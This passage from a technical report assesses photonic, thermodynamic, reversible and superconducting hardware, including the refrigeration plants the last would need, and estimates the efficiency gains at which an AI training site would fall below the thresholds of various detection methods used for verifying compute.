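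Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) gives a newer estimate that is closer to language models. It describes a small model that divides its work between Z1, the company's next chip, and an FPGA, a configurable digital chip. The model would use an estimated 0.29 microjoules per token, 97% of it in the FPGA. Extropic estimates that an H100 would use 139 times as much energy at 10% utilization and 14 times as much at 100%. The estimates for both systems exclude the final step of scoring every possible next token, and the estimate for Extropic's system also excludes the energy of moving data between its two chips.

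That final step accounts for most of the arithmetic in such a small model. With the step on the FPGA, Extropic estimates about 136 microjoules per token. The model uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at Extropic's figure for energy per GPU operation, an H100 would need about 132 microjoules per token for the whole job at 10% utilization and 13 at full utilization, which eliminates the Extropic system's energy advantage. Extropic labels its GPU figure as 32-bit, but the value matches the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity. Without sparsity, the GPU's energy would double. If a GPU did the final step for both systems, the GPU-only system would use about 1.4 times as much energy as Extropic's. Extropic's advantage could be greater in a larger model, where this step is a smaller share of the work.

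All these gains apply to running a finished model. Extrapolating from smaller runs, Extropic also found that its sparsely connected model needs about ten times as many training operations to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. If the same tenfold increase applied to a frontier model trained on conventional hardware, the reference run would grow to 10^28 operations and its site would grow from 210 megawatts to 2,100. A developer that adopted such chips to save energy when serving users could therefore need a much more visible training site.

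Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) limits the claim of up to 10,000 times to "the right workloads". The company has shipped dozens of desktop systems with an earlier chip and plans to offer early access to Z1 in 2027. In July, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent for up to $75 million in US government funding, partly to bring the first Z1 clusters online and test them on generative AI benchmarks.

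Normal Computing advertises up to 1,000 times better energy efficiency on "targeted AI and scientific workloads". It made the claim when it sent the design of its CN101 chip for manufacture, before it had a chip to test.

### Vaire and reversible logic

Reversible logic is digital, so it avoids the precision problems of analog hardware. An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and turns the stored energy into heat when the wire discharges. A reversible chip changes the voltage gradually and returns much of that energy to its power supply for the next operation. The loss per operation is roughly proportional to speed, so twice as many chips at half the speed could do the same work with about half the energy, as long as leakage through the transistors is not the main loss.

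Reversible circuits must be able to run backwards, so they can't simply discard intermediate results. They also need a power supply that can take energy back efficiently. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and the saving occurs between the main power source and the recycling supply. About a dozen research programs have built reversible test chips, mostly with off-chip inductors.

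Vaire, a British company, put the energy-recycling power supply on the chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder on the company's Ice River test chip. If this factor is the ratio of ordinary to actual energy use, the adder used 29% less energy than it ordinarily would. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* similarly reports about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation. Vaire had said that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, including AI, according to Kahn (2025).

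The test covered very little of what an AI processor does. Vaire's technology chief, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company kept the logic simple to focus on the power supply, and that its second chip would aim for competitive performance. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and cites theoretical estimates of up to 4,000 times better efficiency. A 4,000-fold gain would cut energy loss to 0.025% of an ordinary chip's.

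Reversible logic could in principle train any model that a GPU can. If a whole GPU matched the adder's factor of 1.41 at full speed and the other equipment stayed the same, the reference run would need about 175 megawatts instead of 210.

### Claimed, simulated and measured gains

| Hardware and work | Energy gain | Compared with | Evidence | Training large language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
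| Hermes, multiplication only, low precision | 3.5× | H100, rated | Measured | No |
| Hermes, with digital functions, high precision | 0.2–0.3× | H100, rated | Measured | No |
| Ambrogio and colleagues, analog training | 10× | H100, rated | Calculated | Only small networks so far |
| Extropic, black-and-white images | 10,000× | GPU | Simulated, one circuit measured | No |
| Extropic, colour images with a neural network | About 10× | Neural network alone | Simulated | No |
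| Extropic Z1T, without final step | 14–139× | H100 | Estimated | No, training needs about 10× more operations |
| Extropic Z1T, final step on FPGA | 0.1–1× | H100 | Calculated from Extropic's figures | No, same penalty |
| Normal Computing CN101 | Up to 1,000× | Not specified | Company claim | Not shown |
| Vaire, adder | 1.41× | Ordinary logic | Measured | In principle |
| Reversible logic in general | Up to 4,000× | Ordinary logic | Theoretical | In principle |

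## Superconducting computers: refrigeration energy and the plant it requires

Refrigerating a superconducting computer takes hundreds of times more power than its circuits use. Because its logic is digital, it doesn't need the converters that use so much energy in photonic and analog processors.

### How the circuits work

A superconductor loses its electrical resistance only below its critical temperature. A Josephson junction is a switch made of two superconductors separated by a very thin layer of another material. A small current crosses this layer without a voltage. If the current exceeds a certain limit, the junction produces a voltage pulse of a millivolt or two that lasts about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). In the simplest circuits, a pulse stands for 1 and the absence of a pulse for 0. A current circulating in a superconducting ring can store a bit indefinitely because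 no resistance stops it.

imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, puts the energy of one switching event at 2 × 10^-20 joules. Slides by two of its engineers, Malavipathirana and Perumkunnil (2025), in *System Modeling for Advanced AI Superconducting Hardware*, give a value ten times higher. The energy is proportional to the junction's current limit, so the two figures probably describe junctions of different sizes. The wires save energy too, because moving data through them loses almost nothing.

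Niobium, the usual material, superconducts only below its critical temperature of 9.2 kelvin (K), and circuits need to stay well below that. Liquid helium boils at 4.2 K, which makes it a convenient coolant. The newer compound niobium titanium nitride remains superconducting at higher temperatures. Herr, Herr and colleagues (2023) measured a critical temperature of 12.5 K in wires 50 nanometres wide (*Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²*).

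### What it costs to remove a watt

The minimum cost of refrigeration follows from the second law of thermodynamics. When heat Q leaves a cold object at temperature T_c, the object's entropy falls by Q/T_c. The refrigerator uses work W to move this heat, and releases Q + W into surroundings at temperature T_h. Total entropy can't fall, so (Q + W)/T_h must be at least Q/T_c. Rearranged, this gives

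W / Q ≥ (T_h − T_c) / T_c

For a room at 300 K and circuits at 4.5 K, even a perfect refrigerator would need about 66 watts of electricity (295.5/4.5) for each watt of heat it removed. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, it would need only 2.9 watts.

Running the circuits warmer would reduce the energy needed to remove each joule of heat, but might not save any energy overall. Thermal noise grows in proportion to temperature, so each switching event needs proportionally more energy to keep errors equally rare. With a perfect refrigerator, the two effects cancel exactly. The circuits' heat Q plus the refrigeration work W equals Q × T_h/T_c, where T_c is the circuit temperature and T_h is the temperature at which the heat is released. This total stays the same if Q rises in proportion to T_c.

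Real refrigerators need several times the minimum power, and small ones are much less efficient than large ones. The cooler in *Cooling power analysis of a small scale 4 K pulse tube cryocooler* (2023) draws 1.3 kilowatts to remove 0.24 watts of heat at 4.2 K, or about 5,400 watts per watt removed. *Basics of Low-temperature Refrigeration* (2015) gives the example of a 300-watt helium refrigerator that draws 75 kilowatts, or 250 watts per watt removed.

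The refrigerators of CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), are among the most efficient. CERN Courier reports that they use 32 megawatts of electricity to provide the equivalent of 144 kilowatts of cooling at 4.5 K, or about 220 watts of electricity per watt of cooling. CERN had tied part of the suppliers' payment to measured electricity use, and the plants reached 28% of the ideal efficiency, according to *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators (1980-2000)* (2026). *Cryostat Design* (2015) gives 360 watts per watt for modern large systems, but its own efficiency figure of 30% implies about 230. *Heat loads and cryogenics for HE-LHC* (2011) uses 250 for planning, which seems a fair value for a large plant.

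Refrigeration that uses 250 watts for each watt of heat removed can cancel out a large energy saving on the chip. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) compares a superconducting circuit that imitates nerve cells with conventional chips that do the same. If cooling energy is left out, the circuit performs about 140 times as many operations per joule as the best conventional chip in the comparison. If cooling takes 300 watts per watt of heat removed, it performs a third fewer than that chip. A more efficient family of superconducting circuits would still perform about 19 times as many with cooling included, by the paper's estimate. The paper calls the factor of 300 intentionally exaggerated, but the helium plants at the ITER fusion project in France need slightly more than 300 watts per watt.

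### imec's design and Snowcap's claim

imec has designed a stack of 100 circuit boards, about the size of a shoebox, that would perform 20 exaflops (2 × 10^19 operations per second) in a 16-bit format. The stack would give off 1 kilowatt of heat in the cold, and the whole system would draw 500 kilowatts. That is 40 TOPS/W. The advertised figure of more than 100 TOPS/W appears to count 8-bit operations with sparsity, which quadruples the speed.

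Reaching the reference run's peak speed of 2.9 × 10^20 operations per second would take about 15 of these units and 7 megawatts. The baseline digital chips would need 348 megawatts of IT power to reach the same speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the superconducting design is about 48 times as efficient. That advantage would fall to 24 times if the digital chips could use 8-bit numbers and the superconducting ones could not.

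A rough calculation from published figures suggests that 1 kilowatt is a plausible figure for the heat released at low temperature. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit of about 8,000 junctions that does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Herr and colleagues give a switching energy of about 2.9 × 10^-20 joules, and estimate that in practice 21% of junctions switch in each cycle and 65% of the power reaches them. Each multiplication or addition would then use about 3.7 × 10^-17 joules, and a computer running at 20 exaflops would give off about 740 watts.

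The arithmetic fits within the kilowatt, but leaves only 260 watts for memory, switches, and heat leaking in from outside. At the higher switching energy of 2 × 10^-19 joules, each unit would give off about 5.4 kilowatts. The reference run would then need about 79 kilowatts of cooling, which would take 20 megawatts of electricity at 250 watts of electricity per watt of cooling.

The figure of 500 kilowatts of electricity seems cautious, since a large helium plant could remove the kilowatt of heat using 250 kilowatts. But it assumes a fairly large refrigerator. Small coolers like the pulse tube cooler would need 5.4 megawatts for a single unit and nearly 80 megawatts for the reference run. In imec's own modelling, superconducting systems likewise start to beat conventional ones only at tens to hundreds of petaflops (10^15 operations per second).

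Snowcap Compute, a US company that wants to sell this kind of hardware, said at its launch in June 2025 that its platform would handle both AI training and inference. According to Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips*, the company expects about 25 times the performance per watt of today's best chips, including the energy for cooling. If that held for the whole site, the reference run would need about 6 megawatts instead of the 145 it needs on GB200 racks.

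The projections of 6 and 7 megawatts probably share many assumptions, because Snowcap's founding team includes Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, who previously worked on superconducting chips at imec. The similarity of the two figures is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Snowcap planned its first basic chip for the end of 2026, with full systems later. Public reports up to early December 2026 don't appear to include a working chip.

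### The chips that exist

Working superconducting chips are tiny compared with these designs. *Towards Cryogenic Superconductor Classical/Quantum Computing from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Inoue, 2026) lists several that Japanese researchers have made and tested. The last column below adds 250 watts of cooling power for each watt the chip uses.

| Chip | Year | Junctions | TOPS/W without cooling | TOPS/W with cooling |
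|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit multiplier | 2018 | 20,251 | 8.5 | 0.03 |
| 4-bit microprocessor | 2019 | 25,403 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Low-voltage 8-bit arithmetic unit | 2019 | 7,451 | 109 | 0.4 |
| 2 × 2 array for neural networks | 2021 | 9,263 | 382 | 1.5 |
| imec's design, 16-bit | Projected | Trillions | 20,000 | 80 |

None of the working chips matches the 4.2 TOPS/W of a GPU in a GB200 rack, a figure that includes memory. The projected design would have to be about 50 times as efficient in the cold as the best working chip, and at higher precision. Part of the gain would come from using alternating current that oscillates in step with the chip's clock. Many older circuits run on direct current and waste energy distributing it.

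The larger gap is in manufacturing. Herr and colleagues report that earlier chips never exceeded a million junctions per square centimetre, while their design calls for 400 million and 16 layers of metal. *From SFQ to Quantum Sensing* (Rouse, 2026), a presentation from October 2025, shows working wires, junctions and capacitors and three metal layers, with a plan to reach seven by about 2030. On December 1, 2026, imec and the US company Great Sky announced that they would develop proof-of-concept AI chips (Photonics Online, *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*). Those chips combine superconducting circuits with ordinary silicon and are meant for running trained models.

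### Memory and data links

A training machine also needs far more memory than superconducting circuits can provide. Kundu and colleagues put ordinary memory chips at 77 K, next to processors at 4 K. Each board has 2 terabytes of memory and 64 processors, each with a peak of 2.45 petaflops. In their model, 64 of these processors trained language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s.

That speed depends on very fast memory. The comparison assumes an effective bandwidth of 16 terabytes per second for each processor, but the link in the basic design provides only 0.47. Even 0.47 may be too high, because the paper counts the link's total capacity as 30 terabytes per second, while 30,000 wires at one gigabit per second each would carry 30 terabits per second. Kundu and colleagues left the power breakdown to future work.

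The energy for this memory could easily exceed the energy for refrigeration. The reference run would need about 118,000 of these processors. Suppose their memory is at room temperature and uses 4 picojoules per bit, a typical figure for high-bandwidth memory, and that imec's 500 kilowatts per unit leaves it out:

| Memory bandwidth per processor | Memory power (MW) | Total with 7 MW for the imec units (MW) |
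|---|---|---|
| 0.47 terabytes per second (basic design) | 1.8 | 9 |
| 3.35 terabytes per second (same as an H100) | 13 | 20 |
| 16 terabytes per second (speed comparison) | 61 | 68 |

These are maximum values for memory that is always busy. The design's large superconducting caches could reduce memory traffic by holding more data close to the processors. Still, 9 to 20 megawatts looks more realistic for a complete machine than 7, and achieving the full speed advantage might require much more power.

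Cooling the memory to 77 K would help only if the memory used far less energy when cold. ITER's refrigeration plant needs 35 megawatts. Its helium plants use about 24 of those, leaving roughly 11 for 1,300 kilowatts of cooling at 80 K. At that rate, removing each watt of heat from the cold memory would take about 8 more watts.

Superconducting circuits produce signals of a few millivolts, but ordinary chips need about a volt, and *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes the amplification between them as complex and energy-intensive. The cables linking the cold circuits to the room also conduct heat inwards. Joshi (2025), in *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, a presentation from the US defence research agency DARPA, warns that this leakage limits how much cooling is left for computing.

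With only 15 units, though, the links between them need not use much power. Each unit could hold a full copy of a model with 2 trillion weights. If the run has a million steps and each weight change takes two bytes, every unit must send and receive about 7 trillion bits per second. At one picojoule per bit on the cold side, that adds 14 watts to the unit's kilowatt of heat. Optical fibres could carry the data, since they conduct little heat. Grainger College of Engineering's *Very Cold Computing Is a Very Hot Topic* describes lasers that send more than 50 gigabits per second near 4 K, so each unit would need about 140 of them to send its data.

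### The refrigeration plant from outside

The reference run's cold load is about 15 kilowatts if the 1 kilowatt per unit covers everything at 4 K and the main memory is elsewhere. A 50% margin, as in the plans for a possible LHC successor, would bring the refrigerator's capacity to 22 kilowatts. At 250 watts of electricity per watt of heat removed, the refrigerator would draw between 3.6 megawatts at the expected load and 5.4 megawatts at full capacity. Imec's more cautious figure implies 7 megawatts.

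This is close to the size of one of the LHC's eight helium refrigerators. CERN's *P18 cryo visit* describes one that provides 18 kilowatts of cooling at 4.5 K and draws 4.5 megawatts. Such a plant has several distinctive parts:

- In the compressor hall, large electric motors compress helium gas at room temperature to about 20 times atmospheric pressure. This heats the gas, and cooling water carries the heat away.
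- The cold box is a vacuum-insulated steel cylinder. In it, cold gas on its way back from the computers chills the incoming gas. Turbines let the gas expand, which cools it further until some of it becomes liquid.
- Outdoor tanks hold the helium as gas when the machine warms up. The CERN site has 3,000 cubic metres of tanks for gas and 240 for liquid helium.
- Liquid-nitrogen tanks supply the first stage of cooling in many plants. CERN has 100 cubic metres of them at this site.
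- Cooling towers usually release the heat from the compressors. At 7 megawatts, the reference run's site would use only about a quarter of the capacity of a single tower at Google's Omaha site.

Documented plants indicate roughly how much space this takes. ITER's plant provides 75 kilowatts of cooling at 4.5 K, according to Fusion for Energy, the European Union's body for the project. Cold Facts gives the electrical power for its helium plants as 24 megawatts, and ITER's *As cold as it gets* gives 35 megawatts for the whole installation. Assystem, an engineering company that worked on the site, lists the areas. LCLS-II, an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California, has two helium plants in one building. Jefferson Lab's *Cryogenics Plant* gives the capacity of each as 4 kilowatts at 2 K, equivalent to about 18 kilowatts at 4.5 K.

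| Site | Cooling at 4.5 K (kW) | Electricity (MW) | Buildings (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, one refrigerator | 18 | 4.5 | – |
| LCLS-II, both plants | 36 | About 10 | 1,900 |
| ITER | 75 | 24 for helium, 35 in total | 5,400, plus 2,600 outdoors |
| Reference run on imec's design | 15–22 | 4–7 | 800–1,600 |

The building area in the last row is a rough estimate scaled from the other two sites. The computers would add little area because 15 shoebox-sized stacks and their insulation could fit in one room, although the memory and its power supplies would need more space. The refrigeration plant would therefore be most of what an observer could see.

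Some of the plant's parts are large enough to recognise in satellite images. ITER's cold boxes are 20 metres long, although they stand indoors. The cold box on the surface at one LHC site is about 6 metres long and 3 metres in diameter, according to CERN's *LS2 Report*. Linde Engineering is supplying new ones for the LHC that are 14 metres long. LCLS-II has six outdoor tanks of 110 cubic metres each for helium gas and two of 80 cubic metres each for liquid nitrogen. A row of long white tanks is easier to see than a compressor in a closed hall, but tanks for other gases can look much the same.

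### Deliveries of helium and nitrogen

A helium refrigeration plant recycles its helium, so it buys the most before it starts running. The LHC holds 135 tonnes, most of it in the magnets during operation. A superconducting computer has no such magnets, so the 4 tonnes at LCLS-II are probably a better guide to how much it would need. World production is roughly 30,000 tonnes a year, so an order for 4 tonnes would not stand out in national statistics, but the supplier would know the customer and the address.

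Later deliveries would be much smaller. *HTS Potential and Needs for Future Accelerator Magnets* (2025) reports that even well-sealed systems typically lose 5–10% of their helium a year. For a 4-tonne system, that is 200 to 400 kilograms, about as much as one or two hospital MRI scanners contain.

Liquid nitrogen deliveries could add to a site's traffic. Jefferson Lab's *1.0 Cryo at JLab* lists coordinating deliveries of liquid nitrogen and helium gas among the routine tasks of the laboratory's plant operators. How much nitrogen a superconducting computer would need depends mainly on its memory. If the memory in the basic design gave off 1.8 megawatts of heat at 77 K, and the site removed that heat by boiling off delivered nitrogen, it would use about 780 tonnes a day, or some 40 road tankers. No operator would choose that over a refrigerator that recycles the nitrogen. ITER even extracts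 its nitrogen from the air on site, according to its *10,000 tonnes of magnets to cool*. A lack of nitrogen deliveries is therefore poor evidence that a site has no large cryogenic plant.

### How distinctive the plant would be

Few organisations can build helium refrigerators of this size. Linde is supplying the new LHC plants, and Air Liquide built ITER's, which entered service in 2025 according to chemXplore's *Air Liquide*. Jefferson Lab, a US physics laboratory, designed LCLS-II's. A regulator with access to order books could probably list most of the world's large helium plants, but it would be impossible to do this for ordinary chillers or diesel generators. Tracing niobium is less useful because most of it goes into steel.

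The order books would show who bought a refrigerator, but not what it cools. Several other kinds of site have some of the same equipment:

| Site | What it has in common | What could tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Physics laboratory | The complete helium plant | An accelerator or large magnets, and usually a public research programme |
| Quantum computing center | Helium plant and a building full of electronics | Very little from outside |
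| Industrial gas plant | Compressors, cold boxes and tanks | Tankers arrive empty and leave full |
| Hospital | Helium deliveries | Small quantities and no large compressors |

Quantum computing is the most serious source of confusion, because many quantum computers also use superconducting circuits, though at a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero. Most of today's machines have their own small refrigerators, and IBM is joining modular units, each with its own cooling hardware, into larger systems. But SQMS Center's *Large-Scale Cryogenics* describes work at the US laboratory Fermilab on central helium plants for future quantum data centers. If these become common, a helium plant beside a computer building will be much weaker evidence of AI training.

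For now, a superconducting training site could draw much less power than a GPU site but have a more distinctive feature, its large helium plant. Suppose a hypothetical region has 1,000 sites that draw between 5 and 10 megawatts, and one of them trains AI on superconducting hardware. Power records alone leave 1,000 candidates. If ten of the other sites also have a large helium plant, looking for these plants cuts the list to 11, few enough to inspect. This works only if investigators know that such hardware exists and have access to supplier records or sharp images. If the region also had 100 quantum computing centers with large helium plants, the list would grow to more than 100.

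Correctly identifying a plant would still leave its computing capacity very uncertain. An 18-kilowatt refrigerator could support about 180,000 H100e at the efficiency of imec's design, enough for the reference run, but only about 3,500 H100e at the efficiency of the best working chip in Inoue's list. Neither figure is adjusted for number format.

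## How much more efficient hardware would have to be

A training site becomes hard to find once it draws no more power than many ordinary buildings and factories do. The detection threshold is the facility power below which a given method of observation no longer separates the two. Dividing the baseline site's power by this threshold gives the efficiency multiplier at which the method stops working:

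break-even multiplier = baseline power / detection threshold

The reference run needs 210 megawatts on today's digital chips. To bring that down to a threshold of 100, 10 or 1 megawatts, hardware would have to be about 2, 21 or 210 times as efficient as those chips.

| Efficiency multiplier | Facility power (MW) | Energy over 100 days (GWh) | GB200 racks with the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 210 | 500 | 1,160 |
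| 3 | 70 | 170 | 390 |
| 10 | 21 | 50 | 116 |
| 30 | 7 | 17 | 39 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 5 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column shows the site's power divided by 181 kilowatts, the power one Nvidia GB200 rack needs, including its share of cooling. At a multiplier of 1,000, the whole run would need only slightly more power than one rack.

These multipliers apply to the whole facility's energy use. Replacing only the processor gives a multiplier of at most 2.35, which is just enough to get below 100 megawatts.

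### How common sites of each size are

No official threshold separates "large" electrical loads from ordinary ones. A task force of NERC, the North American grid reliability body, could not agree on a megawatt figure, according to a presentation by Matevosyan of the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a non-profit that studies power grids. ESIG leaves the decision to the local utility or grid operator, which calls a load large if it materially affects the system. A 20-megawatt site could therefore be large on a rural network and unremarkable in an industrial port. The thresholds of 100, 10 and 1 megawatts are round numbers supported by rough counts of other sites.

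Sites above 100 megawatts are rare enough for utilities to plan for them individually. ESIG's *Historical and Modern Large Loads* compares such a site's consumption to a small city's, and ESIG's *Grid Integration of Large Loads* (2026) describes new loads of hundreds of megawatts as far larger than traditional ones. There appears to be no public national count of these sites, but *Combined Heat and Power (CHP) Technical Potential in the United States* (Hampson, Tidball and colleagues, 2016) gives some idea. It estimates how much generating capacity commercial sites could install to supply their own electricity and heat. It found 174 sites with room for more than 20 megawatts, 132 of them universities, with a combined potential of 8,026 megawatts. Since each had room for more than 20 megawatts, at most 56 could have had room for 100 or more.

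The real number of large consumers is higher. Hampson and colleagues sized each plant to the site's demand for heat, so commercial sites would often still need electricity from the grid. They also left out capacity already installed and counted factories separately. Their study predates the AI boom and lists only one data center with a potential above 20 megawatts, whereas the 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database average 206 megawatts of facility power.

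Other sites are much more common between 10 and 100 megawatts. The US government counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average more than 70 megawatts each, and ERCOT listed 157 mines and data centers as medium loads in April 2026. Epoch AI says its search may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, which together could hold significant computing capacity.

European figures show how much more common data centers are at lower power levels. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a study by EY and Borderstep for the European Commission, analyses the first reports under the EU's disclosure rules for data centers. The median site had 1.3 megawatts of IT power. The table compares these reports with the US estimates, which use slightly different size classes.

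| Power | US commercial sites, by potential on-site generation | EU data centers that reported, by IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 174 above 20 MW, and some of the 1,084 between 5 and 20 | 55 |
| 1–10 MW | 15,535 between 1 and 5 MW, and the rest of the 1,084 | 402 |
| 0.5–1 MW | 37,939 | 140 |
| Below 0.5 MW | 185,628 above 0.05 MW | 101 |

Only about 35% of the EU's estimated 2,199 data centers reported, so the last column is also an undercount.

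ESIG's *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025) notes that ordinary residential, commercial and industrial customers were seldom large enough to require special adjustments to a utility's forecast. At a multiplier of 30, the reference run would need 7 megawatts and would probably fall into this group. At a multiplier of 1,000, it would need no more power than many large shops or schools.

### Which signs fail first

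Each method of observation has its own threshold, so a site would not disappear from all of them at once. The table gives rough thresholds for several of the signs described earlier.

| Sign | Above 100 MW | 10–100 MW | 1–10 MW | Below 1 MW | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-load process in Texas | Yes | From 75 MW | No | No | 2.8 |
| Power swings seen from the wider grid | Yes | Above about 40–60 MW | Unlikely | No | 3.5–5 |
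| Warm spot in a Landsat image | Yes | Above about 12–60 MW | No | No | 4–18 |
| Data center recognisable in satellite images | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | 21 |
| Warm chiller in a sharp thermal image | Yes | Yes | Down to one chiller | Doubtful | 120 |
| Duty to report in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | From 0.5 MW of IT power | 350 |

The value for power swings comes from comparing the reference run's estimated swing of 52 megawatts with the 10 to 15 megawatts that Dominion Energy's operators noticed. The size of swing that operators notice could be quite different on another grid.

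The Landsat value comes from the earlier example of 120 chillers in one pixel. Their warm spot would shrink to the satellite's detection limit at a multiplier between 4 and 18.

A fast meter at the site's own grid connection has no fixed detection threshold in megawatts. If the whole site used a tenth of the power, the regular power swings from training would be a tenth as large, but so would the other loads that could mask them. The swings would become harder to find only if the new hardware also drew steadier power.

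The signs that last longest as hardware becomes more efficient are also the least specific. A 2-megawatt site might have a single chiller, and a sharp thermal image would show it running, but thousands of commercial buildings have similar equipment. The EU's reporting duty covers sites of almost any size but depends on operators to comply. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that coarse energy monitoring may catch only large-scale violations, and that smaller ones may require more precise methods.

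### Where each kind of hardware stands

The next table shows the results for each type of hardware as multipliers relative to the 210-megawatt baseline. The claimed figures, and Extropic's simulated ones, appear as if they held for a whole training site, though most of them apply to narrower tasks.

| Hardware | Measured | Simulated or calculated | Claimed by a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Below 1 (Lightmatter) | 2.7 (*SKYLIGHT*) | 10 (Lumai), 90 (Q.ANT) |
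| Analog in-memory | Below 1 (Hermes) | 2 (Ambrogio and colleagues) | – |
| Thermodynamic | No complete chip | 10–10,000, for small images (Extropic) | 1,000 (Normal Computing) |
| Reversible | 1.2 (Vaire's adder) | Up to 4,000, in theory | 2 (Vaire) |
| Superconducting | Below 1 (small test chips) | 10–30 (imec) | 35 (Snowcap) |

No measured result reaches 2.1, the lowest break-even multiplier. Even the best result for IBM's Hermes, which counts only low-precision multiplication, would give about 1.7 if the rest of the site stayed the same. GB200 racks, which are ordinary digital hardware, already reach 1.4 on their rated figures.

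The simulated photonic and analog designs would bring the site's power to between 75 and 105 megawatts, which is around the first threshold and far above the second. Only imec's superconducting design comes near a multiplier of 21 for a whole machine, and whether it reaches 21 depends mostly on how much power its memory needs.

Several of the claims, if true, would put the reference run well below 10 megawatts, but no company has demonstrated them by training a large language model.

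### Smaller and larger runs

Power is proportional to the number of operations, so a run ten times as large needs hardware ten times as efficient to fall below the same threshold.

| Size of run | Baseline power (MW) | Break-even at 100 MW | Break-even at 10 MW | Break-even at 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 21 | Already below | 2.1 | 21 |
| 10^27 (reference run) | 210 | 2.1 | 21 | 210 |
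| 10^28 | 2,100 | 21 | 210 | 2,100 |

A run of 10^26 operations is small by current standards but still relevant, since GPT-5's training was even smaller. Under the reference run's conditions, GPT-5's training would need about 13 megawatts. An efficiency multiplier of 1.3 would bring that below 10 megawatts, and GB200 racks already provide slightly more than that multiplier. Conventional hardware is therefore efficient enough to make the site for a run of this size hard to recognise in satellite images.

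At 10^28 operations, the same run would need more power on baseline hardware than any site in Epoch AI's database now has. imec's projected multiplier of 10 to 30 would reduce that power to between 70 and 210 megawatts. A superconducting machine of that size would still need a very large grid connection and a helium plant at least ten times as large as the reference run's.

The baseline range for the reference run is 105 to 400 megawatts, so hardware would have to be about 10 to 40 times more efficient to bring the run down to 10 megawatts. If the run took nine months instead of 100 days, the required efficiency gain would fall from 21 times to about 8 times.

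### How much room physics leaves

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for any computer that discards information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one and lowers the computer's entropy, so at least this much heat has to leave it:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit at 300 K, about room temperature. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) points out that real devices use far more energy than this.

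The limit allows about 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns against comparing this directly with a chip's operations per joule, because one arithmetic operation involves many bits. In the rough conversion from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it discards 8 bits, or about 10 counting intermediate results.

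If each operation erases 10 bits, the reference run would have to give off at least 29 megajoules of heat. That is 8 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 3.3 watts over 100 days. The baseline site's 210 megawatts is about 60 million times that, so the Landauer limit does not rule out any of the break-even multipliers. Reversible computers could in principle go lower, because they avoid erasing bits.

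The human brain suggests that large gains are possible in practice too. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the brain is between about 30 and 3,000 times as efficient as current digital AI hardware. A site with hardware that efficient would need between 70 kilowatts and 7 megawatts for the reference run. The comparison depends on how many operations the brain performs, which is very uncertain.

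Conventional chips should run into other limits long before Landauer's. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far they can still improve. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all digital chips. In their model, the energy of one operation has two parts, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

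energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy of one transistor switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. Ho and colleagues assume one charged wire per switch. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is its length, and V is the voltage.

| Quantity | Today | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (J) | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 |
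| Switches per 4-bit operation | – | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (F/m) | 2 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 |
| Wire length per transistor (nm) | About 240 | 12.5 to 190 |
| Voltage (V) | About 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The lowest number of switches comes from a simple 4-bit multiplier circuit with about 300 transistors, roughly a tenth of which switch at a time. Real chips need many more transistors for control.

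The energy used by the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut it by a factor of 49. Transistors can in theory switch at as little as 36 millivolts, but the current through a transistor that is on would then be only about four times the current through one that is off. Ho and colleagues expect the extra error correction to cancel most of the benefit.

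They repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. They assumed that an operation's energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit limit is a sixteenth of this, or 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. That is 207 times the H100's rated 16-bit efficiency.

Later work has adopted this estimate without revising it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses nearly the same values, and Forethought rounds the remaining room for improvement to a factor of 200.

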